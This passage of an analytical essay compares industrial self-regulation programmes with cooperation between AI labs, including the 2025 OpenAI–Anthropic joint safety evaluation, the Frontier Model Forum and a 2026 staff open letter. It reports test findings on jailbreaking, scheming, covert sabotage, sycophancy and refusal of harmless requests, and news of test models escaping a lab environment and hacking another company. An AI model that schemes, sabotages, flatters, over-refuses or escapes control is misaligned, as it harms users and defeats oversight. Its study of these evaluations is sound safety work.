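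It isn't clear how much a shared identity contributed to cooperation in SEMATECH. The member companies kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996. SEMATECH also expanded to companies from other countries, so its members evidently did not need a permanent foreign rival to keep cooperating. This is consistent with the program being worth the money, but loyalty to the industry could also have kept it going.

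SEMATECH limited what members had to share. Its representative Goodall said in Silicon Semiconductor that it was essential to identify what companies can work on together and what has to stay competitive. This may be harder for AI labs. A method for testing whether a model deceives its users seems safe to share, but a thorough test of an unreleased model can reveal a lot about its abilities and when it might come out.

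### Responsible Care: a shared code without penalties

SEMATECH's members wanted better technology, which each of them could use. Safety is different, because a company can benefit from its industry's good reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. The American chemical industry had this problem with Responsible Care, a program its main trade association started in 1989.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the origins of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. People who didn't live near a plant hardly distinguished between chemical companies, so even a careful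 company couldn't repair its reputation alone.

Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much, so in principle a company could comply by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

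This makes Responsible Care an unusually relevant test. The program had a common goal and the backing of chief executives, who signed the yearly reports. The association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year where members could discuss problems and learn from each other. In Canada, the industry presented the program as "an ethic, an attitude," according to *Voluntary Codes*. If contact and shared values were enough to make companies act more responsibly, members should have cleaned up faster than other companies.

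King and Lenox checked this with government records on 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies, for the years 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how toxic it was and added up each plant's emissions. If $E_t$ is a company's weighted emissions in one year and $E_{t+1}$ its emissions in the next, its improvement is the drop as a share of the average of the two years:

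$$\text{improvement} = \frac{E_t - E_{t+1}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(E_t + E_{t+1})}$$

They then asked how much faster emissions fell from 1990 on, once the program was running, than in the three years before. The table gives the change in the yearly rate of improvement, in percentage points. The second and fourth rows come from comparing each company or plant with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between them.

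| What King and Lenox compared | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Companies, each with itself | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, each with itself | +19.3 | +10.7 |

Member companies hardly sped up at all, and non-members sped up more in every comparison. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned critics' attention toward companies outside it.

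King and Lenox also compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. On this measure, members improved a little more slowly than non-members. But when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically reliable, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore fairly confident that the program didn't speed up its members' progress, and much less confident that it slowed them down.

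Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The program might also have improved things that the researchers didn't measure, such as worker safety. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Lenox later told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that this was mainly due to public pressure and more efficient production.

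King and Lenox also found that companies with higher emissions than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. They warn of a "smoke screen" in which outsiders can't easily tell good companies from bad ones because both follow the same code, so membership gives the worst companies some protection.

King and Lenox think the program may have been weak because it protected the industry's reputation. Polluted air harms the public, but it harms the polluter only if people notice and blame the company. A trade association can therefore help its members by improving public opinion of them, even if they pollute as much as before. AI labs that present themselves as one responsible community could face the same temptation. Staff who are proud of that community might even see less reason to check whether every lab in it acts responsibly.

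By 2002 the association had replaced the program's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party checks. Chemical Processing later described mandatory compliance and auditing as features of Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report and says the research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program. King also argues there that successful programs rely on pressure from regulators or outside organizations, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules.

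### INPO: inspections by other companies' staff

The American nuclear industry had more success. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to help each other run them more safely.

INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include staff on loan from other utilities. Staff at the plant being inspected may later help inspect another company's. No other industry has come so close to a joint evaluation. These inspections also meet several of the contact conditions, because the visitors and hosts do the same kind of work, share a goal and have the support of their chief executives.

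Utilities supported the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because one company's accident could ruin the others. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the industry supported INPO because it recognized that any one utility's actions affect all of them. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, refers to the same idea.

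This gives visiting engineers a strong reason to be honest, because their own employer may suffer if they overlook a dangerous fault out of friendliness. Whether testers at AI labs have the same reason depends on whether an accident at one lab would hurt the others. A disaster with one company's model could bring strict regulation for all of them, but a smaller incident might send that company's customers to a competitor.

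INPO also had a regulator behind it, the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." According to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, the NRC licenses nuclear plants, inspects them and can fine their owners. INPO doesn't have those powers, but King and Lenox report that it twice passed its findings on a plant to the NRC. In one case the NRC then ordered the plant to shut down.

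Rees calls INPO's system "communitarian regulation" and devotes a chapter to "industrial morality," so in that account, shared standards among nuclear professionals contributed a great deal to its success. King and Lenox put more weight on the threat of punishment. The two causes are hard to separate, because a professional may both value a colleague's good opinion and fear the regulator. The comparison with Responsible Care favors King and Lenox's explanation, since the chemical companies had shared standards and many meetings but nobody to enforce the code.

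However, the two industries differed in other ways. Far fewer companies ran nuclear plants, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that helped another improve its reactor wasn't usually helping it win customers. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout, so INPO can't take all the credit for making them safer.

In 1991, the World Association of Nuclear Operators began its own peer reviews, drawing on INPO's experience, according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*. The useful question about the standards body that AI labs are planning is whether anyone outside the labs will see its findings and be able to act on them.

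### Staff who deal with outsiders

Even when organizations cooperate, most of their employees never meet anyone from the other side. Researchers call the few who do so as part of their job "boundary spanners." At an AI lab, these would include the people who arrange and carry out a joint evaluation.

Richter, West and colleagues (2006), in *Boundary spanners' identification, intergroup contact and effective intergroup relations*, studied 53 work groups in five health care organizations. Boundary spanners who identified strongly with their own group had more harmonious and productive relations with other groups when they also identified strongly with the organization as a whole, which supports the idea of dual identity. The study found limited evidence that contact between groups made a difference.

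This suggests that loyal employees can make good go-betweens, so a lab might not need to send its least committed people to work with a rival. But the groups in the study belonged to the same organizations, which paid everyone's salary and could settle disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic employees have no common employer, so their loyalty to AI safety would have to sustain cooperation without one.

Contact between separate organizations can go badly. Ramarajan, Bezrukova and colleagues (2011), in *From the outside in*, surveyed 833 Dutch peacekeepers whose work brought them into contact with members of other organizations. Those who had more of this contact reported more bad relationships with outsiders, including problems with the work and with cultural differences. Some of this is expected, since people who never deal with outsiders can't quarrel with them, and the finding doesn't show that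 the peacekeepers became more prejudiced. But it is a useful warning for joint evaluations, in which the same few people will have to handle late access, missing documents and disputed results.

Engineers sometimes cooperate with competitors without any program. In 1987, the economist Eric von Hippel described how engineers at American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, traded technical know-how with engineers at rival companies. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another mill who might know the answer. The other engineer usually helped if the information wasn't vital to their employer, and expected similar help in return.

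These engineers didn't need to feel that they belonged to one group. Someone who gave bad advice or never returned a favor could expect fewer answers next time, so incentives can explain most of the behavior. But the engineers also had to judge whether a competitor's employee was competent and honest, and they learned quickly if they were wrong, which could make their opinions of individual rivals more accurate. Safety researchers who trade advice about a test could learn about each other in the same way, though they would learn much less about how a rival lab makes decisions.

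### Where cooperation lasted

SEMATECH and INPO both lasted. Chipmakers stood to gain cheaper research and utilities stood to gain protection from each other's accidents, important benefits that they couldn't easily get alone. The chemical companies also faced a common threat, but each could benefit from a better reputation without doing much to earn it, so a common threat alone does not ensure that rivals will cooperate.

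The members also kept competition out of their joint work. SEMATECH limited what companies shared, while regulation had already removed much of the competition between the utilities. AI labs may find this the hardest feature to copy, because they sell the same models they would be testing for each other.

For safety, the contrast between INPO and the early Responsible Care program suggests that members need an outsider who can monitor them and punish violations. Two cases can't prove this, especially since the programs differed in many other ways. Researchers also tend to study programs that became large and well known, so rivals who gave up after a few meetings hardly appear in this literature.

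A sense of community may still have helped by making people answer a phone call, lend their best engineers or admit a mistake sooner than a contract would require. But researchers did not separate its effect in any of the three industries from the effects of money, fear of accidents and regulation.

Most of these studies also measured something other than bias. King and Lenox measured emissions, Irwin and Klenow measured spending, and the airline researchers measured mainly how employees coped. Only the bank survey compared how people judged their own side and the other, and it couldn't establish whether those judgments were correct. So INPO could have made every nuclear plant in the country safer while the engineers at each one kept believing theirs was the best run.

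## Joint safety testing and industry bodies

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, several large American developers share information through an industry body, and three labs plan to set common safety standards. If cooperation can make safety staff at different labs see themselves as one group, it should do so through these arrangements. But so far they seem to have involved few people, who could do much of the work without meeting. AI labs have nothing like the nuclear industry's inspections, in which engineers from one company examine another company's plant.

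### The 2025 joint evaluation

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in late August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between labs.

OpenAI's staff tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with four of OpenAI's: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The testers used Claude through a public API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

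OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- whether a model obeys its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them
- whether users can talk it out of its safety training, known as jailbreaking
- whether it makes things up, known as hallucination
- whether it schemes, meaning that it deceives people in pursuit of a hidden goal

Anthropic's tests focused more on how models behave in long and unusual situations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, the researchers had Claude-based agents generate thousands of simulated interactions with the models. They also wrote fictional scenarios that gave a model a chance to do harm, such as by blackmail. An investigator agent also examined each model in 50 sessions of about 100 turns each, without a fixed script.

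| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Obeying the developer over the user | Claude models level with o3 or slightly ahead |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini ahead of Claude models |
| OpenAI | Hallucination | Claude models often declined to answer; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more things up |
| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 best; o4-mini weak, as was Opus 4 with reasoning turned on |
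| Anthropic | Helping with simulated misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than o3 or Claude models |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Present in every model, with the worst cases most common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | Most common in o3, at about 4 percent in extreme cases; under 1 percent in Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Overall alignment | o3 better than Opus 4 in most respects |

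### Did either lab favor its own models?

Anthropic's testers found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's own Opus 4, then its most capable public model, on most of what they measured. They also wrote that they were "somewhat concerned" about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3, including both Claude models.

The weaknesses in Anthropic's methods would tend to favor Claude, which makes the finding that o3 beat Opus 4 more convincing. The researchers relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the results, and a Claude model might give higher marks to behavior that resembles its own. Most of the tests also used a setup that didn't follow OpenAI's recommendations for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. These weaknesses are more of a concern where Claude did better, as in the tests of simulated misuse, but OpenAI did not dispute those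 results and wrote that they broadly matched problems it was already working on.

OpenAI's testers were also careful to qualify their results, once in Anthropic's favor and once in OpenAI's. In a jailbreaking test, they found that the automatic grader had made mistakes, and reported that the Claude models did about as well as o3 after allowing for them. In a test of conflicting instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3, but OpenAI pointed out that it had built this test by searching for weaknesses in its own models, so the comparison may have favored Claude.

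Interpreting the results left more room for favoritism. In the hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, and when they did answer, their accuracy was still low. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up. Which behavior is safer depends on what the user needs, since a wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than no answer. OpenAI acknowledged that the refusals showed awareness of uncertainty, but stressed that they made Claude less useful and recommended "specific attention" to the problem in Claude models.

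Anthropic made a similar judgment about sabotage. Its own models succeeded more often at secretly undermining a task, which the researchers attributed mainly to Claude's greater general ability. After they adjusted for ability, o4-mini looked relatively effective at sabotage. The adjustment makes sense for testing whether a model has a special talent for evading oversight, but the unadjusted results, in which Claude comes out worse, are more useful for judging how much damage a model could do. Both companies chose defensible interpretations that suited them.

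OpenAI's response to Anthropic's criticism looks the most like own-lab favoritism. OpenAI wrote that o3's good results reinforced its internal findings. It also wrote that the weaknesses in its other models "generally align with our own active research priorities" and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, a newer model that Anthropic had not tested. OpenAI thus took both good and bad results as confirmation that it was on the right track. It may have been right, and companies usually write about themselves this way, so the wording may reflect corporate publicity more than what the safety staff believed.

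The choice of tests also fits more than one psychological theory. OpenAI described some of Anthropic's tests, including those on whistleblowing, as exploring "specialized domains" and "less conventional scenarios." This resembles ingroup projection, because it treats OpenAI's priorities as the normal ones. But OpenAI also said these tests were valuable because they covered situations its own did not, which is what Hewstone and Brown hoped for when they proposed that each group contribute a different strength.

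We can't tell from the two reports whether staff at either lab were biased. The labs ran different tests, so their results could not contradict each other as directly as results from the same tests could. If both had run the same tests and each had found its own models safer, at least one would have been wrong. Each company also knew that the other would publish its own findings and could respond to an unfair report in kind. The testers may therefore have written fair reports while privately believing that their own lab was far more careful.

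Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August, before the joint test results appeared, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that both companies said the ban was unrelated to the tests. Working together on safety evidently hadn't made the companies trust each other in business. They still published the results, which suggests that cooperation on safety can survive a commercial dispute, although the testing itself was already over.

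### The agreement that fell through

Anthropic expected closely coordinated tests to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio," as eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reported. The company also stressed the value of publishing test materials so that others could examine models without a formal partnership. OpenAI wanted more standardized tools and thought that independent evaluators, such as the American and British government institutes, could be particularly useful here. Public tests help everyone judge models by the same standard, but they give staff at different labs less reason to work together.

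In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless discussed a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A short Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each company would get API access to the models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data.

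OpenAI and Anthropic never carried out the deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that it reached the contract stage but was "abandoned for unknown reasons." Ehsan took this from a summary of the coverage on The AI Daily Brief, so there is little evidence that the companies abandoned the deal rather than postponed it. The two labs do not appear to have published any further tests of each other's models since 2025.

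Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests possible reasons for the agreement's collapse. One is that a tester learns where a competitor's model is weak, which companies normally protect as a trade secret. Another is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Neither explains the collapse very well, because the agreement covered only models that customers could already use through an API, and the companies had promised not to keep each other's data.

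Legal liability is a more plausible reason. If a rival warns a lab in writing about a dangerous flaw and the lab sells the model anyway, anyone the model later harms can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who proposed similar tests at a conference, said that the liability "would be enormous." A lab can avoid receiving such a warning by refusing the tests. Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable and that only a rule for all companies would solve the problem. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published each other's criticisms in 2025, so the risk apparently did not deter them.

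Nothing suggests that the safety staff had refused to work together. Executives at other companies liked the idea too. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, called it "the smartest safety idea in months." Support from authorities, one of Allport's conditions, can look easy to arrange when executives praise cooperation in public, but it is worth much less if they or their lawyers later decline to sign.

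The agreement would also have left out testing before release, which matters most because the lab can still fix a dangerous model or decide not to sell it. A rival that may test the model only after its release has less influence over that decision and learns less about how the lab reaches it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated more readily when both stood to gain. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, write that the companies' leaders "can't stand each other" but formed an alliance out of self-preservation as the Trump administration prepared its rules for evaluating AI. This fits Sherif's theory better than the idea of a shared identity, because a common interest brought the companies together even though their leaders still disliked each other.

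### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a member-funded industry body for developers of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders and several charitable donors also committed more than $10 million to a separate AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to their security, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This could make safety staff more willing to believe warnings from other labs. An engineer who hears about a flaw from a competitor may wonder whether the competitor is exaggerating or trying to slow the engineer's lab down. The same warning may be easier to accept if it comes through a channel that the engineer's own employer helped set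 up and also uses to warn others.

Reporting a flaw can embarrass a company, so regular reports would also be a sign of trust. But little is public about what the members have told each other since they signed. They might be exchanging details of serious incidents, or sharing only what they would have published anyway.

Members have also used the Forum to share information about Chinese companies that copy their models, mainly through distillation. Stopping this copying is close to a superordinate goal in Sherif's sense. A company trying to copy several American models may use similar methods on each, so a lab that spots one attempt can help the others recognize later ones.

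It also unites the labs against a common outsider, so their bias may turn against Chinese companies instead of shrinking. The members have good reason to object to copying, but whether a Chinese company copied an American model doesn't show how carefully it tests its own models. American safety staff who mostly hear about DeepSeek or Alibaba as copiers may find it hard to judge those companies' safety work fairly.

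In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were in a dispute over OpenAI's alleged use of Claude to help build its own models. This was not necessarily distillation, but Anthropic considered it a breach of Anthropic's terms. If Anthropic's staff would excuse such conduct more readily at OpenAI than at a Chinese company, cooperation may have led them to include OpenAI in their group without making them any fairer.

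### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set safety standards for the AI industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came up with the idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

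The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. A few days after Amodei's call, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

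*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the three companies' plan as of late September. The authority would write rules on how labs test models before release and report safety incidents, and on how outside auditors are certified. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had discussed several well-known candidates for chief executive. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

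Shared incident reporting may do the most to help staff judge rivals fairly. A common definition of a serious incident would make it harder for researchers to hold a rival to a stricter standard than their own lab. If both labs had to report the same kinds of incidents in the same format, employees could also compare their records without relying on rumors or company announcements.

The plan leaves out federal oversight, an important part of its model, FINRA. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, and it operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The labs also wanted federal oversight at first, but Stan reports that this proposal stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead "without government oversight," according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group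 Takes Shape*, and nobody has said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules. As planned, the body looks more like the early Responsible Care program than like INPO, whose members also answered to a strong regulator.

Using outside auditors would be an improvement on Responsible Care, whose members at first graded their own progress, but it would create less contact between labs than INPO created between utilities. An engineer who spends two weeks inspecting a competitor's plant learns how the competitor works and may go home with a lower opinion of their own plant. If professional auditors do the inspecting, lab employees will only read the results. Auditors may well be more impartial, so the best arrangement for safety may not be the one that most changes how staff at different labs see each other.

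The three labs could become a more close-knit group than the broad "people who make AI safe." Brewer's theory predicts that people feel more loyalty to small, distinctive groups, and three founders who write the rules for everyone else would be such a group. They might also treat their own practices as the definition of safe development. A company with a different approach, such as studying smaller models in more depth, could then look careless mainly because it had no say in the standards.

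Outside pressure on the labs has grown since September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI jointly committed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. On December 3, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitment is voluntary, but the risk of angering the government puts some pressure on the companies to comply.

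### The joint statement on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding both their methods and the names of the algorithms. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

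In this statement, the two companies showed more restraint than rivals usually do. Either lab could have announced the discovery alone, claimed the credit, and impressed customers and researchers. They agreed on what to say, when to say it, and what to keep secret, and each had to trust the other not to reveal more. People at both labs probably had to discuss a sensitive matter with each other, although executives and lawyers may have handled most of those conversations.

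However, it is weak evidence about favoritism. The flaws were in cryptography that other people had designed, so neither lab had to criticize the other's models or admit a fault in its own. Both labs also had a strong practical reason to coordinate, because one careless announcement could have helped attackers before anyone had time to prepare.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, for example by fixing prices or limiting how much they sell. Warning another lab about a dangerous flaw has little to do with either, but agreeing to delay new models is much closer to limiting sales, even if the labs' only motive is safety.

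Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and gave airlines as an example of competitors that do this. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption anyway. It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Claims Journal. Someone familiar with the bill said that Congress had added it to an annual defense bill, but in September any AI proposal looked unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

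These positions are compatible if Lehane meant only tests and warnings. An exemption for sharing information would not obviously cover a joint slowdown, which is when staff would most need to know whether they could trust a rival. Two researchers could discuss how a model behaved in a test but still have to avoid discussing when their companies planned to release their next models. They might come to respect each other's work without learning much about whether the other company would keep a promise to slow down.

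Critics also fear that cooperation on safety could turn into a cartel. Ehsan argues that two dominant labs could certify each other's models and keep out smaller competitors without making AI much safer. Large companies can spread the cost of extensive testing over many customers, but a new company may be unable to afford it. These concerns are a reason to have outsiders judge whether a standard reduces danger or mainly protects the companies that wrote it. They don't justify abandoning testing, since some safety measures are worth their cost even if they favor large companies.

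Friendlier relations between labs would not ease this worry. A price-fixing ring can meet all four of Allport's conditions, because its members may treat each other as equals, share a goal, cooperate closely and have their bosses' full support. They may like each other more as a result, while their customers pay higher prices.

### Contact conditions in practice

The arrangements differ in how well they meet the contact conditions. Most of the entries on participants are estimates because the companies have published little about who takes part.

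| Arrangement | Equal status | Common goals | Cooperation | Support from leaders | Staff taking part | Meetings in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 joint evaluation | Roughly, with API access on both sides | Partly, since each lab gains if the other's models do worse | Little, since each ran its own tests | Yes | Probably small teams | Not required |
| Abandoned 2026 agreement | Yes, on paper | Partly | Little | Not enough to complete the deal | None for testing | None for testing |
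| Frontier Model Forum | Formally, though members differ in size | Yes against outside threats, less clearly for members' own flaws | Mostly sharing information | Yes | Probably a few specialists from each member | Probably some |
| Planned standards body | Among the founders, but perhaps not for later members | Partly, since strict rules may cost some labs more | Yes, while they draft the rules | Yes | A working group so far | Probably some |
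| Cryptography statement | Apparently | Yes | Agreeing on the text and timing | Yes | Probably very few | Unknown |

Cooperation is the weakest point of the joint evaluation, because each lab could have done most of its testing with only access and a few emails from the other's staff. In Ghosh's factory experiment, workers' attitudes improved only where they had to coordinate continuously. Judging by that result, drafting common standards may do more to change attitudes than exchanging test results, although it could also lead to more arguments.

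The small number of participants limits any effect on a whole company. If 30 of a lab's 3,000 employees took part in a joint project, and each came to rate the rival's safety work 0.16 points higher out of 10 (equivalent to the average effect in Lowe's review), the lab's average rating would rise by less than 0.002 points, assuming nobody else changed their mind. That is too small for a company-wide survey to detect, though the participants' opinions may carry extra weight if they advise executives or train new staff.

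Many more people can read the results of joint tests than can take part in them. An Anthropic engineer who has never met anyone from OpenAI can read that Anthropic's own testers found o3 better aligned than Opus 4. The engineer can't easily dismiss that finding as a competitor's boast, and it corrects an inflated opinion of Anthropic's models more directly than a friendship with someone at OpenAI would.

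## What lab staff do across company lines

Formal cooperation involves few employees, but many others deal with rival labs on their own initiative. They sign the same open letters, write papers together, meet at workshops and move between labs. This could express a shared identity or help create one, but much of it could also come from fear, money or ambition. Some staff also attack rivals in public or turn against their own employer.

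### A letter that rivals signed together

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of AI development. They wrote that the leading companies thought they were close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They also wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of the whole field. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

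That day the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the site's list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Estimated share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 11–18% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 4–8% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | – |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – |

The last column is rough because estimates of staff numbers differ. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in May 2026 according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, but roughly 5,000 in June according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Plans To Double Its Workforce, Eyes 8,000 Employees*, so it probably had between 4,000 and 8,000 in July. Google and Meta employ so many people outside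 AI that a share of their total staff would mean little.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, at least four in five employees had not signed on the first day. The total number of signatures rose to 1,324 within a week, which doesn't change those proportions much. Safety staff may have signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues, but nobody seems to have counted them. The list also includes recruiters, salespeople and the head of pretraining at Anthropic, whose team builds the base models behind Claude.

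The signatories call themselves "employees of frontier AI companies," a different group from "people who make AI safe." The first group excludes academics and government testers, and it includes people whose job is to make models more capable. It also includes everyone at each lab, and in the research on ingroup projection, subgroups competed over who set the standard when the larger group fully contained them.

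### What the signatories wrote about each other

Seventy signatories added public comments, which are the closest thing to a sample of how lab staff talk about the industry when they address it together. None claimed that their own lab was safer than another. Only one, a data engineer at Meta, named competitors, agreeing with Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and describing an incident at OpenAI as a warning that "we" weren't prepared. A Google employee worried that "my company" was making the race more dangerous.

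Some comments by lab staff suggest a shared identity. A software engineer at Google wrote that coordination would become possible once "all of us in China & the US and at the various labs" saw that the others also wanted to slow down. An anonymous Anthropic employee contrasted people at frontier labs with politicians and everyone else, who, the employee said, still suspected that AI capabilities were marketing.

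Some signatories included China in their group, and others did not. One OpenAI researcher thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. Another OpenAI employee wanted the United States to keep its lead, while a Google engineer wanted to work with China. Kessler and Mummendey found in Germany that when people adopted a wider "us," conflict with a new "them" could also increase, and a few of these comments fit that pattern.

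However, the comments are weak evidence of what people think in private. Someone writing under a joint letter has reason to be polite about the other companies whose employees signed it. The 70 commenters are also self-selected and make up only 6 percent of the people on the list.

The signatories disagreed about the policy. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

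### Other reasons to sign

Shared alarm explains much of why employees at different AI companies backed a letter calling for a slowdown. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed the week before that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment, reached the internet and hacked another company. People at every lab could be alarmed by this without feeling any closer to each other. They also didn't need to meet, since two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter.

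Signing the letter also makes sense for someone who thinks poorly of rival labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a situation in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer a slower race. An employee who thinks their own lab is careful and the others are reckless should want a shared slowdown more than anyone, because it would mostly restrain the others. Signing is therefore compatible with extreme favoritism toward one's own lab as well as with none.

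Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who signed were also agreeing with their employers. Both companies had already called for ways to slow development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. So employees of either company risked little by signing, and some may have seen it as supporting their own lab.

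The letter also had 62 signatories at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an argument against this kind of centralized regulation the same day, as Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. Some of the 62 may have signed before they knew Zuckerberg's view, but they were clearly not repeating a company line. On this question, at least, they sided with people in their profession at other companies.

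Huxiu also mentions academics and practitioners who suspected that the leading labs were trying to change the rules through regulation because they had fallen behind. A shared commercial interest could bring rivals together, but that explanation fits the companies better than the individual engineers, most of whom wrote about risk.

Signing a joint statement seems to commit people to little. In an earlier example from 2023, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction, TIME reported. Three years later, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly couldn't stand each other.

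### Siding with a rival against the Pentagon

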